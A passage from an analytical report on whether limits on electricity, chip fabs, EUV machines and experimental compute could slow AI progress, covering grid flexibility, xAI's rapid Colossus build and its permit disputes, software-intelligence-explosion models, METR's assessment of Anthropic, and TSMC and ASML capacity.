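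| Share of yearly use given up | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A 0.25 percent cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Norris and colleagues spread it over 85 hours because most cuts are partial, and the data centres keep at least half their power in 88 percent of those hours. Losing 0.25 percent of a year's computing costs an AI company much less than tripled power prices, and a company with batteries might lose no computing.

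CSIS, by contrast, finds "effectively no 'spare capacity'" nationwide, and argues that every gigawatt of new data centres needs a matching gigawatt of reliable generation. The two findings are compatible because CSIS is describing peak hours, when little capacity is left over. Norris and colleagues found that average demand was only 53 percent of the peak. A data centre that needs full power all year requires new power plants, while one that can cut its use at peak hours can run on existing plants for the rest of the year.

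The more serious objection is that electricity has to reach the data centre. Norris and colleagues left out the limits of transmission lines and how quickly power plants can change their output. They warn that a large new customer could overload local lines even when the region has power to spare, so their figures are not an accurate estimate of what the grid can accept. They do not suggest that the country can meet its needs without new power plants and a larger grid. They may have been too cautious in one respect, because they ignored the reserve capacity that utilities keep above past peaks.

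The spare grid capacity is also spread across the country, while data centres cluster. PJM's area could take 13 GW at the 0.25 percent level and 24 GW at 1 percent. CSIS expects Virginia, only part of that area, to have at least 20 GW of data centres by 2030, including those already running. Any new factories or electric heating would compete for the same capacity.

Google, for one, has agreed to cut its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. When PJM proposed to make such cuts compulsory if too few customers volunteered, data centre companies complained that existing customers faced no such obligation, and utilities doubted that PJM had the authority. Epoch AI seems right to read this as opposition to that particular proposal. Still, 76 GW is an estimate, and nobody has tried such an arrangement at anything like that scale.

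### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

xAI, founded in 2023, was trying to catch up with older rivals. On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis was online, 122 days after work began. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and helped to build the system, says that systems of this size typically take "many months to years". The first training run began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived.

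xAI saved time by moving into an existing factory instead of putting up a new building. CSIS reports that, instead of waiting for the grid, the company rented gas generators small enough to travel by road, which cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. According to Epoch AI, xAI also installed turbines before it had permits for them, and bought a gas plant overseas, took it apart and imported it.

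xAI had a working data centre after 122 days, but perhaps not one at full power. The chips alone could draw 70 MW, and TechRadar cites doubts at the time that the generators on site could power all 100,000 of them. Colossus later grew to about 300 MW and more than 200,000 chips, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

The local health department approved permits for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, ten months after Musk's announcement, and campaigners appealed two weeks later, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. By then xAI had reportedly used as many as 35 turbines without permits. It eventually obtained permits for them or removed them under legal pressure, DeSoto County News reports.

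On the day of that appeal, an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2. SpaceX says that Colossus 2 came online in 91 days. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that xAI installed at least 27 turbines at Southaven between August and December 2025, again without air permits. Together they can generate 495 MW and, by the NAACP's estimate, could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

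Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits for the turbines. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026. In June, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Moon (2026), in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*. On October 19, the court refused a Justice Department bid to end the case, and on October 30 it refused xAI's own request. Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines did not qualify as mobile sources and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. xAI and SpaceX also face a proposed class action over noise from the plant.

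The power equipment has been expensive, but it has cost less than the rest of the project. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mainly large batteries for its data centres, according to Electrek (2026). SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on more gas turbines, according to The Next Web. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists $20.5 billion of capital spending on AI in the 15 months to March 2026, about seven times the planned spending on turbines.

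Building quickly has also been lucrative. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all 300 MW of the first Colossus for $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, with a rolling right for either side to cancel at 90 days' notice, so the income may not last. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. That is too optimistic, because it compares the rent for the first Colossus with a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the second, a figure that almost certainly leaves out the chips. At the $30 million per megawatt that Epoch AI uses for a complete data centre, 300 MW would cost $9 billion, or about seven months' rent.

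The legal penalties look small next to these sums. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for a full year, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion, roughly one month of Anthropic's rent. An order to shut down the turbines would do more damage, because the chips would sit idle.

### Can every builder do the same?

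Colossus shows that one determined company can cut a lead time from two years to four months. It is weaker evidence that the whole industry could do the same, because some of xAI's shortcuts work only while few others use them. The Southaven turbines average about 18 MW each, so supplying 100 GW with them would take about 5,500 turbines, or about 200 plants the size of Southaven. The first companies to look for spare turbines and empty factories with good gas supplies will find the best ones, and later companies will have to wait for manufacturers to make more turbines.

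Regulators may also become less tolerant. According to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, the federal Environmental Protection Agency has since ruled that turbines like those at Southaven need permits before they can run. That decision and Judge Brown's ruling make it riskier for another company to copy xAI.

Forecasters should distinguish between two effects of higher prices. Higher prices can increase total supply by persuading manufacturers to add shifts and factories, as emergency government spending has done in wars and pandemics. They can also move one buyer ahead of another without increasing supply. An AI company that outbids a utility for a turbine still adds to total AI capacity, but one that outbids another AI company does not.

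So far, power has not stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But the companies that set these records are the best able to outbid others, so the record could keep rising while smaller builders fall behind.

SpaceX doubts that data-centre builders can keep finding enough power on Earth. It told investors that the growth of data centres was already placing "unsustainable strains on terrestrial power grids, supply chains, and the environment". The company has a commercial interest in that view, since it hopes to start launching solar-powered data centres into orbit as early as 2028.

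## The case that limited compute need not limit AI progress

Even if lead times restrict compute for several years, and neither money nor substitutes can do much about it, AI models could still improve, because researchers also find better training methods, data and designs. The shortage would slow AI progress only to the extent that this research needs compute too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the compute used to train new models, to run AI agents that do research, and to run experiments that test new ideas. A shortage of compute for any of these could slow AI progress, but most of the dispute is about experiments.

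### Better software on the same chips

Tom Davidson made the case for progress without more hardware in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he called a rough research note. He starts from when AI can do all the work of an AI researcher. The number of researchers then depends on how many copies of the AI the available chips can run. Suppose a million chips run 100,000 copies, and the copies find a way to halve the compute each one needs. The same chips can then run 200,000 copies, which look for the next improvement. If each round comes faster than the one before, the result is what Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion. This requires no new factories or power plants, so their lead times would not slow it.

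Davidson thinks the best objection is that AI research depends on experiments, because researchers usually cannot tell which ideas work until they have trained models. With a fixed number of chips, a huge staff of AI researchers would soon be designing experiments about as well as possible, and adding more researchers would not help. Progress might still continue at a high, steady speed, but a sceptic can answer that the easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more experiments than the last and progress slows down again.

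### A formula for the disagreement

Both sides use a formula that economists developed for machines and workers:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is human and AI research labour combined. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the work that depends on compute. The number r measures how easily labour can replace compute, and a lower r means replacement is harder. If K and L both equal 1 today, Y also equals 1.

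When r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At r = −0.5, for instance, it is 0.1 for a hundred times today's labour and 0.01 for ten thousand times. With unlimited labour, that term disappears and leaves

Y = (aK^r)^(1/r) = a^(1/r) × K

So if compute stays at today's level and r is negative, progress can never go faster than a^(1/r) times today's pace. With a = 0.5, the limit is 4 times today's pace if r = −0.5 and 32 times if r = −0.2. If r is zero or higher, there is no limit.

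The table shows how many times faster than today software would progress with more labour and the same compute, again with a = 0.5.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Davidson treats a as less important than r and sets it at 0.5 throughout. But halving a to 0.25 squares the limit, which rises from 5.7 to 32 at r = −0.4 and from 32 to 1,024 at r = −0.2. A forecaster using the formula therefore needs evidence for both a and r.

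### Which value of r?

In a blog post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4 from a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated how readily factories replace workers with equipment. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but thought the rest of the economy was a reasonable guide. It concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

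Davidson thinks r for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Factory data cover changes in the number of workers, but AI researchers could also become cleverer and think faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The data also come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply it by thousands. Estimates of r over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize their work around whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers might reorganize theirs in days or weeks.

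He gives more weight to a direct judgement about the maximum speed. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones early, he finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. In the formula, limits of 10 and 30 times correspond to r = −0.3 and r = −0.2. These values restate his informed opinion about the maximum speed, so the formula adds no independent support for it. Epoch AI's figure does come from measurement, but the data are from factories.

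Davidson also writes that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results in the early stages, when labour is up to 1,000 times the human contribution. The results are similar when labour is ten times the human contribution, but at 1,000 times, progress is 10 times faster with a value of −0.2 and 32 times faster with a value of 0.

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that these need no less compute as software improves, because the largest runs grow too. Davidson answers that over the previous ten years the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If they were essential, software progress should have slowed.

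Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers can substitute for each other in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

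On that basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), so r is about 0.6, which removes the limit altogether. When they assumed instead that only near-frontier experiments count, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of such experiments also rises. Whether the data support a compute limit therefore depends on which experiments matter.

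The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. That assumption sets the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate may also be wrong, because adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

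Even without a compute limit, an intelligence explosion requires research to speed up faster than new ideas become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates from three areas of AI research that meet this condition, but calls the evidence on compute limits mixed. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

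### Taking compute from other users

A leading company's compute can also grow faster than the world total if the company takes a larger share of it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers and the systems that choose which posts and ads Google's and Meta's users see, among others.

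How long the three can outgrow the total depends on their starting share and on the two growth rates:

years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(companies' growth ÷ world's growth)

Suppose the compute of all three companies quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, while the world's total triples. If their combined share starts at 30 percent, they would reach half of the world's compute in ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 1.8 years. If it starts at 20 percent, they would take 3.2 years. The table gives both times for other growth rates, counting from the end of 2025.

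| Companies' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to half of world compute | Years to all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1.8–3.2 | 4.2–5.6 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.1–1.9 | 2.6–3.4 |
| 4× | 2× | 0.7–1.3 | 1.7–2.3 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 2.8–5.0 | 6.6–8.8 |

The second row is the most useful for the next few years. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The three companies could then reach half of the total by the end of 2027. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves, so the three companies could not reach all of it.

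If a real shortage slowed growth in the world total, the three companies would use up this source of compute sooner. The gain is also limited. Going from 20 or 30 percent of the world total to all of it would multiply their compute by 3.3 to 5, equal to 16 to 21 months of world growth at 2.5 times a year. A deal such as Anthropic's rental of Colossus from xAI adds nothing to their combined share.

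Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, and thought competition from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. It sees no reason for progress to stop abruptly once these companies can no longer take over compute from other users. Chips would keep improving, and the companies could still train new models and do research with the compute they have.

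### Getting more work from each chip

Running AI models became more efficient in 2026. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of its chips grew 2.6 times. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A forecaster who counted only chips, or their rated speed, would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

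In the formula, this raises L more than K. It helps companies serve customers and run more AI researchers, but it does not mean that training a model or testing an idea takes less compute. A single year's figure also does not establish a trend.

Past gains in training efficiency are harder to measure. Epoch AI warns that estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them can change a result almost tenfold. Better training data may account for most of the gains. Much of the rest may come from a few changes in method that bring larger gains as training runs get larger. If so, part of past software progress depended on growth in compute, and software progress would slow if that growth did. A forecaster who assumes that efficiency will keep improving at its past rate while compute stays flat would then be too optimistic.

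### Choosing better experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could help by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and training language models. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results. In every run, the same second AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single H100 chip, so the tested model's programming ability did not affect its score. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing time.

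The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the expert's computing time divided by the model's time to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

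The limit on progress in the formula is proportional to K. If AI researchers got 2.3 times as much from every experiment, then at r = −0.4 the limit would rise from 5.7 to 13 times today's pace. Four more doublings, which would take a year at the recent rate, would raise it another 16-fold. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

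Two findings are good reasons not to extend the trend that far. The models reached the experts' scores sooner, but the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a newly invented component. The human submissions contained none either, so this doesn't show that the models are behind the experts, but the gains from known methods may run out.

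The tasks were also much easier to check than most research at a leading company, because a model could get a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see their scores. Because every run used one chip for one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time, not that a company could do the same research with half as many chips.

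One test comes close to measuring how well labour replaces compute. When Opus 5.0 was made to think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, at 53 percent higher total cost. The confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The extra thinking also runs on chips, which a company short of every kind of compute would have to take from other uses.

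### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast on an index that combines many benchmarks, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

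*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

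Training compute is only part of what a company uses. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, which is the formula above with r = 0 and a = 0.45. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is 3.5 times as fast. With ten times as much of both, it is ten times as fast. Once he accounts for growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. By his account, a cap on compute would have prevented a good part of the acceleration, even though AI was doing more of the research.

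Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubled pace to the labour it would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Software is only one source of better models, so she estimates that software progress must be two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and r is 0, that takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the figure to about ten because discoveries get harder, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

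A labour increase of that size is too small to settle the value of r. In the table of speeds, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast if r = −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if r = 0, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between the two. Anthropic's compute was also not fixed, since its spending on it was growing about fourfold a year. The results would differ clearly only after labour had grown perhaps a thousandfold with little growth in compute. Progress would then be about 5 times as fast as at the start with Epoch AI's value of r, and 10 to 32 times as fast with Davidson's range.

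## Chip factories, lithography machines and memory

AI companies have fewer ways round a shortage of chips than a shortage of electricity, which they can ease by renting generators or switching to batteries at peak hours. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, ASML makes all the EUV machines, and three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make nearly all the HBM. Early in 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough power for their planned data centres. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, they told him that they had started working on power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Customers who want more chips have a reason to tell their supplier this. But new chip factories do have some of the longest lead times in the chain, so chip supply is probably the input that forecasters can most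 safely treat as fixed.

### From a decision to full output

A chip factory, or fab, houses very expensive machines in a cleanroom. Builders first put up the shell and the cleanroom, where ventilation replaces all the air every few seconds. Suppliers then deliver and install the machines. In the last stage, called the ramp, engineers raise the number of wafers produced and the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

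| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Build the fab | 2–3 years |
| Ship, reassemble and test an EUV machine | many months |
| Ramp to full output | 1–2 years |
| Design a complex chip for a new process | 2–3 years, partly during construction |

Building a fab and ramping it up to full output takes three to five years in total, according to the times Wei gave on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where he said several times that there were "no shortcuts". This is close to the four or five years Edelman and Ho give for a new cutting-edge factory. A fab that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would open around 2029 and reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

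The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, which explains why customers cannot easily switch to another manufacturer. Intel may have spare factory capacity, but Nvidia would have to redesign a chip for Intel's process and then spend another year or two getting it into volume production.

TSMC names its manufacturing processes after lengths in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Nvidia's Rubin and the latest AI chips from Google and Amazon all use 3 nm. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process that has reached its target, but in April 2026 it announced three more 3 nm factories. Volume production should start in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

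The Tainan date is only about a year after the announcement, far less than the two to three years Wei gives for a new building, so TSMC must already have had all or much of the building. In Japan, TSMC changed its plans for a second fab and assigned it to 3 nm. The Arizona building was complete by April 2026, but volume production will start at least 14 months later. That is still about a year earlier than TSMC first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*.

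A forecaster who counts only the fabs that a company has assigned to a process will miss some of what it can make, because the company can reassign other buildings in its pipeline and bring some of them forward by a year. In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which Wei thought would pay for four or more fabs, and said it was building 13 fabs for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan. Wei gave no dates for the new Arizona fabs because the schedule depends on the market. Any that TSMC had not begun by July can add little before 2029.

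### How many chips could the EUV machines print?

Forecasters can estimate a ceiling for later years by counting lithography machines. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, did this for 2030 in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026). When the interviewer asked how much capacity Google would have by the end of 2027, Patel answered "Buy my data," but he gives every step of the 2030 calculation.

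An EUV machine prints the finest patterns on a chip by projecting light from a kind of stencil onto the wafer. A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 printed layers, about 20 of them made with EUV. A pass is one trip of a whole wafer through the machine to print one layer. Patel gives these figures for a gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Rubin chips:

| Type of wafer | Wafers per GW | EUV passes |
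|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm | 6,000 | 0.9 million for both this row and the next |
| Memory | 170,000 | |
| Total | 231,000 | 2.0 million |

The split implies that a memory wafer needs only about five EUV passes, but there are so many memory wafers that they take up a large part of the machines' time.

Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. In a year it completes

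75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = 591,300 passes

One gigawatt therefore needs the full output of 3.4 machines for a year (2,000,000 ÷ 591,300), which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could print enough for 200 GW of new data centres a year.

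By this measure, Sam Altman's wish for a gigawatt a week in 2030, or 52 GW a year, looks possible, since it would take about a quarter of the machines. But other buyers have similar plans. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will probably each need as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk wants to launch 100 GW a year into space. Together that makes 256 GW a year, not counting the chips needed for phones.

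The next table varies Patel's assumptions. It starts with 275 machines and adds what ASML might deliver from 2026 to 2030. The results are in gigawatts a year and are calculated without rounding 3.4 up to 3.5, so his own case comes to 207 GW instead of 200.

| ASML's yearly output | Machines by the end of 2030 | All for AI | Half for AI | A quarter for AI | Half for AI, at 100 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
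| Stays at 65 | 600 | 177 | 89 | 44 | 118 |
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 207 | 103 | 52 | 138 |
| 110 from 2028 | 755 | 223 | 112 | 56 | 149 |
| Grows 30% every year | 863 | 255 | 128 | 64 | 170 |

ASML's growth affects the ceiling less than throughput and AI's share of the work do, because those two apply to every machine. In the bottom row, ASML makes nearly three times as many machines in 2030 as in the top row, but the ceiling is only 44 percent higher, because the machines last for many years and much of the 2030 total already exists. Patel ignored throughput improvements for simplicity, although ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts.

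He also counted machines that will arrive too late. A machine delivered in late 2030 will spend months being reassembled and tested, so it will print almost nothing that year. If ASML follows the third row and we count only machines delivered by the end of 2028, the total is 535 machines and the ceiling falls to 158 GW.

All these figures are far above what the industry adds now. Patel estimated that the United States would add roughly 20 GW in 2026. The 275 machines he started with could print chips for about 81 GW a year. Even if the rest of the world added another 10 GW, AI would need less than 40 percent of the machines' time. So something other than EUV is limiting the supply of AI chips in 2026.

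A limit on gigawatts also doesn't set a fixed limit on compute, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. Rubin performs about 5,000 trillion, which is 16 times as many, but its power draw is less than 16 times as high. If compute per watt grows by a factor of 1.4 every year, 100 GW of chips made in 2030 would do the work of 384 GW of chips made in 2026. The number of EUV passes per gigawatt will change too. A chip that draws more power for its size needs fewer wafers per gigawatt, and a process with more EUV layers needs more passes per wafer. Forecasters who care about compute should count wafers and estimate how much compute each one will provide, because converting to gigawatts first only adds uncertainty.

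### ASML has already raised its plans

Patel was fairly confident that even a very aggressive expansion would take ASML's output only a little above 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at around 65 standard EUV machines, slightly below his figure for that year. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates this into 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If ASML succeeds, it will reach Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

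Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that in July ASML planned to begin this expansion by making better use of its existing space. In September it also began building a second large campus in Eindhoven. In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that ASML was looking for more capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

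ASML's output in 2027 is therefore close to fixed, but its output in 2028 was still under discussion in October 2026, so this part of the ceiling is reliable for a little over a year. Patel had good reasons to be cautious. He describes a supply chain of more than ten thousand companies, and each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, which Carl Zeiss makes with a small, highly specialized staff. These constraints make it unlikely that ASML could double its output in a year, but they don't rule out a 30 percent increase two years in a row.

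Price is not much of an obstacle. The three and a half machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the complete data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML tripled its prices, the extra $2.4 billion would add less than 5 percent to the total, even if the machines, which last ten years or more, were charged entirely to one year's chips. Patel suggests that an investor could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, then sell that right to a desperate chipmaker, but he doubts that ASML would agree. Such a deal would mostly affect who got the machines, though it might also persuade ASML to make more.

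### Cleanrooms run out first

According to Patel, the shortage in 2026 and 2027 is of cleanroom space, which chipmakers need before they can install machines. EUV lithography machines become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029.

Counting 3 nm wafers gives a much lower ceiling on AI chip production than counting EUV machines. TechNode, citing supply-chain sources, put TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.9 to 2.1 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for 35 to 38 GW of Rubin chips a year if TSMC made nothing else on those lines.

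TSMC also makes chips for uses other than AI. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI takes up just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take up 86 percent in 2027.

| Share of 3 nm wafers used for AI | GW of Rubin chips a year |
|---|---|
| 60% (2026) | 21–23 |
| 86% (2027) | 30–33 |
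| 100% | 35–38 |

New fabs will at first add little to the supply from today's 3 nm lines. If Tainan and Arizona together averaged 20,000 wafers a month over 2027, they would supply another 4 GW. Older AI chips made on 5 nm lines are a more substantial addition, since those lines still brought in more of TSMC's revenue than 3 nm did in the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast of more than 50 GW of data centres in 2027 therefore depends on a lot of supply from outside today's 3 nm lines. Some of the new data centres may open with only part of their chips.

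The best evidence that money cannot quickly raise this ceiling comes from Google. Patel infers from wafer orders and data centre contracts that Google realized in late 2025 that it needed many more of its own AI chips and asked TSMC for them. By his account, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026 and told Google to plan for 2027. Nvidia had ordered earlier, with commitments that it could not cancel. If one of the richest companies in the world can buy at most 10 percent more chips at a few months' notice, supply for the next year is almost fixed.

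TSMC has been more optimistic about the machines it needs. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because the company works with its suppliers well in advance. Three months later, ASML expected to fall short of its customers' demand. The two companies could both be right if TSMC gets every machine it has planned for while its rivals wait, or if it set its plans according to what ASML could deliver.

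TSMC is also short of capacity for packaging, the stage that joins processors to their memory. A lack of packaging capacity caused the chip shortage in 2023. Wei said in July that a lack of packaging was limiting his customers' growth, and that he would welcome their use of Intel's competing technology, which would let TSMC sell more wafers. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, so companies can expand it faster.

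### Taking wafers from phones

AI companies can also take 3 nm capacity from other users, and SemiAnalysis points to smartphones as the source. It calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now going into phones would make about 700,000 Rubin processors, or 1.5 million of Google's AI processors. TSMC's revenue moved in this direction between the first and second quarters of 2026, with the share from phones falling from 26 to 22 percent and the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rising from 61 to 66 percent.

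Phone makers are giving up some of this capacity willingly. Apple used most of the 3 nm output in 2025 and is moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm capacity for AI chips. AI chips will move to 2 nm later and compete with phones there as well.

Diverting TSMC's 3 nm wafers from other products to AI can provide only a one-time gain. Raising AI's share from 60 to 86 percent increases the number of AI wafers by 43 percent, and going from 86 to 100 percent would add only another 16 percent. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the first step covers less than five months of growth and the second about two. After that, the number of 3 nm wafers for AI can grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity, and any faster growth in computing power has to come from better chips or other production lines.

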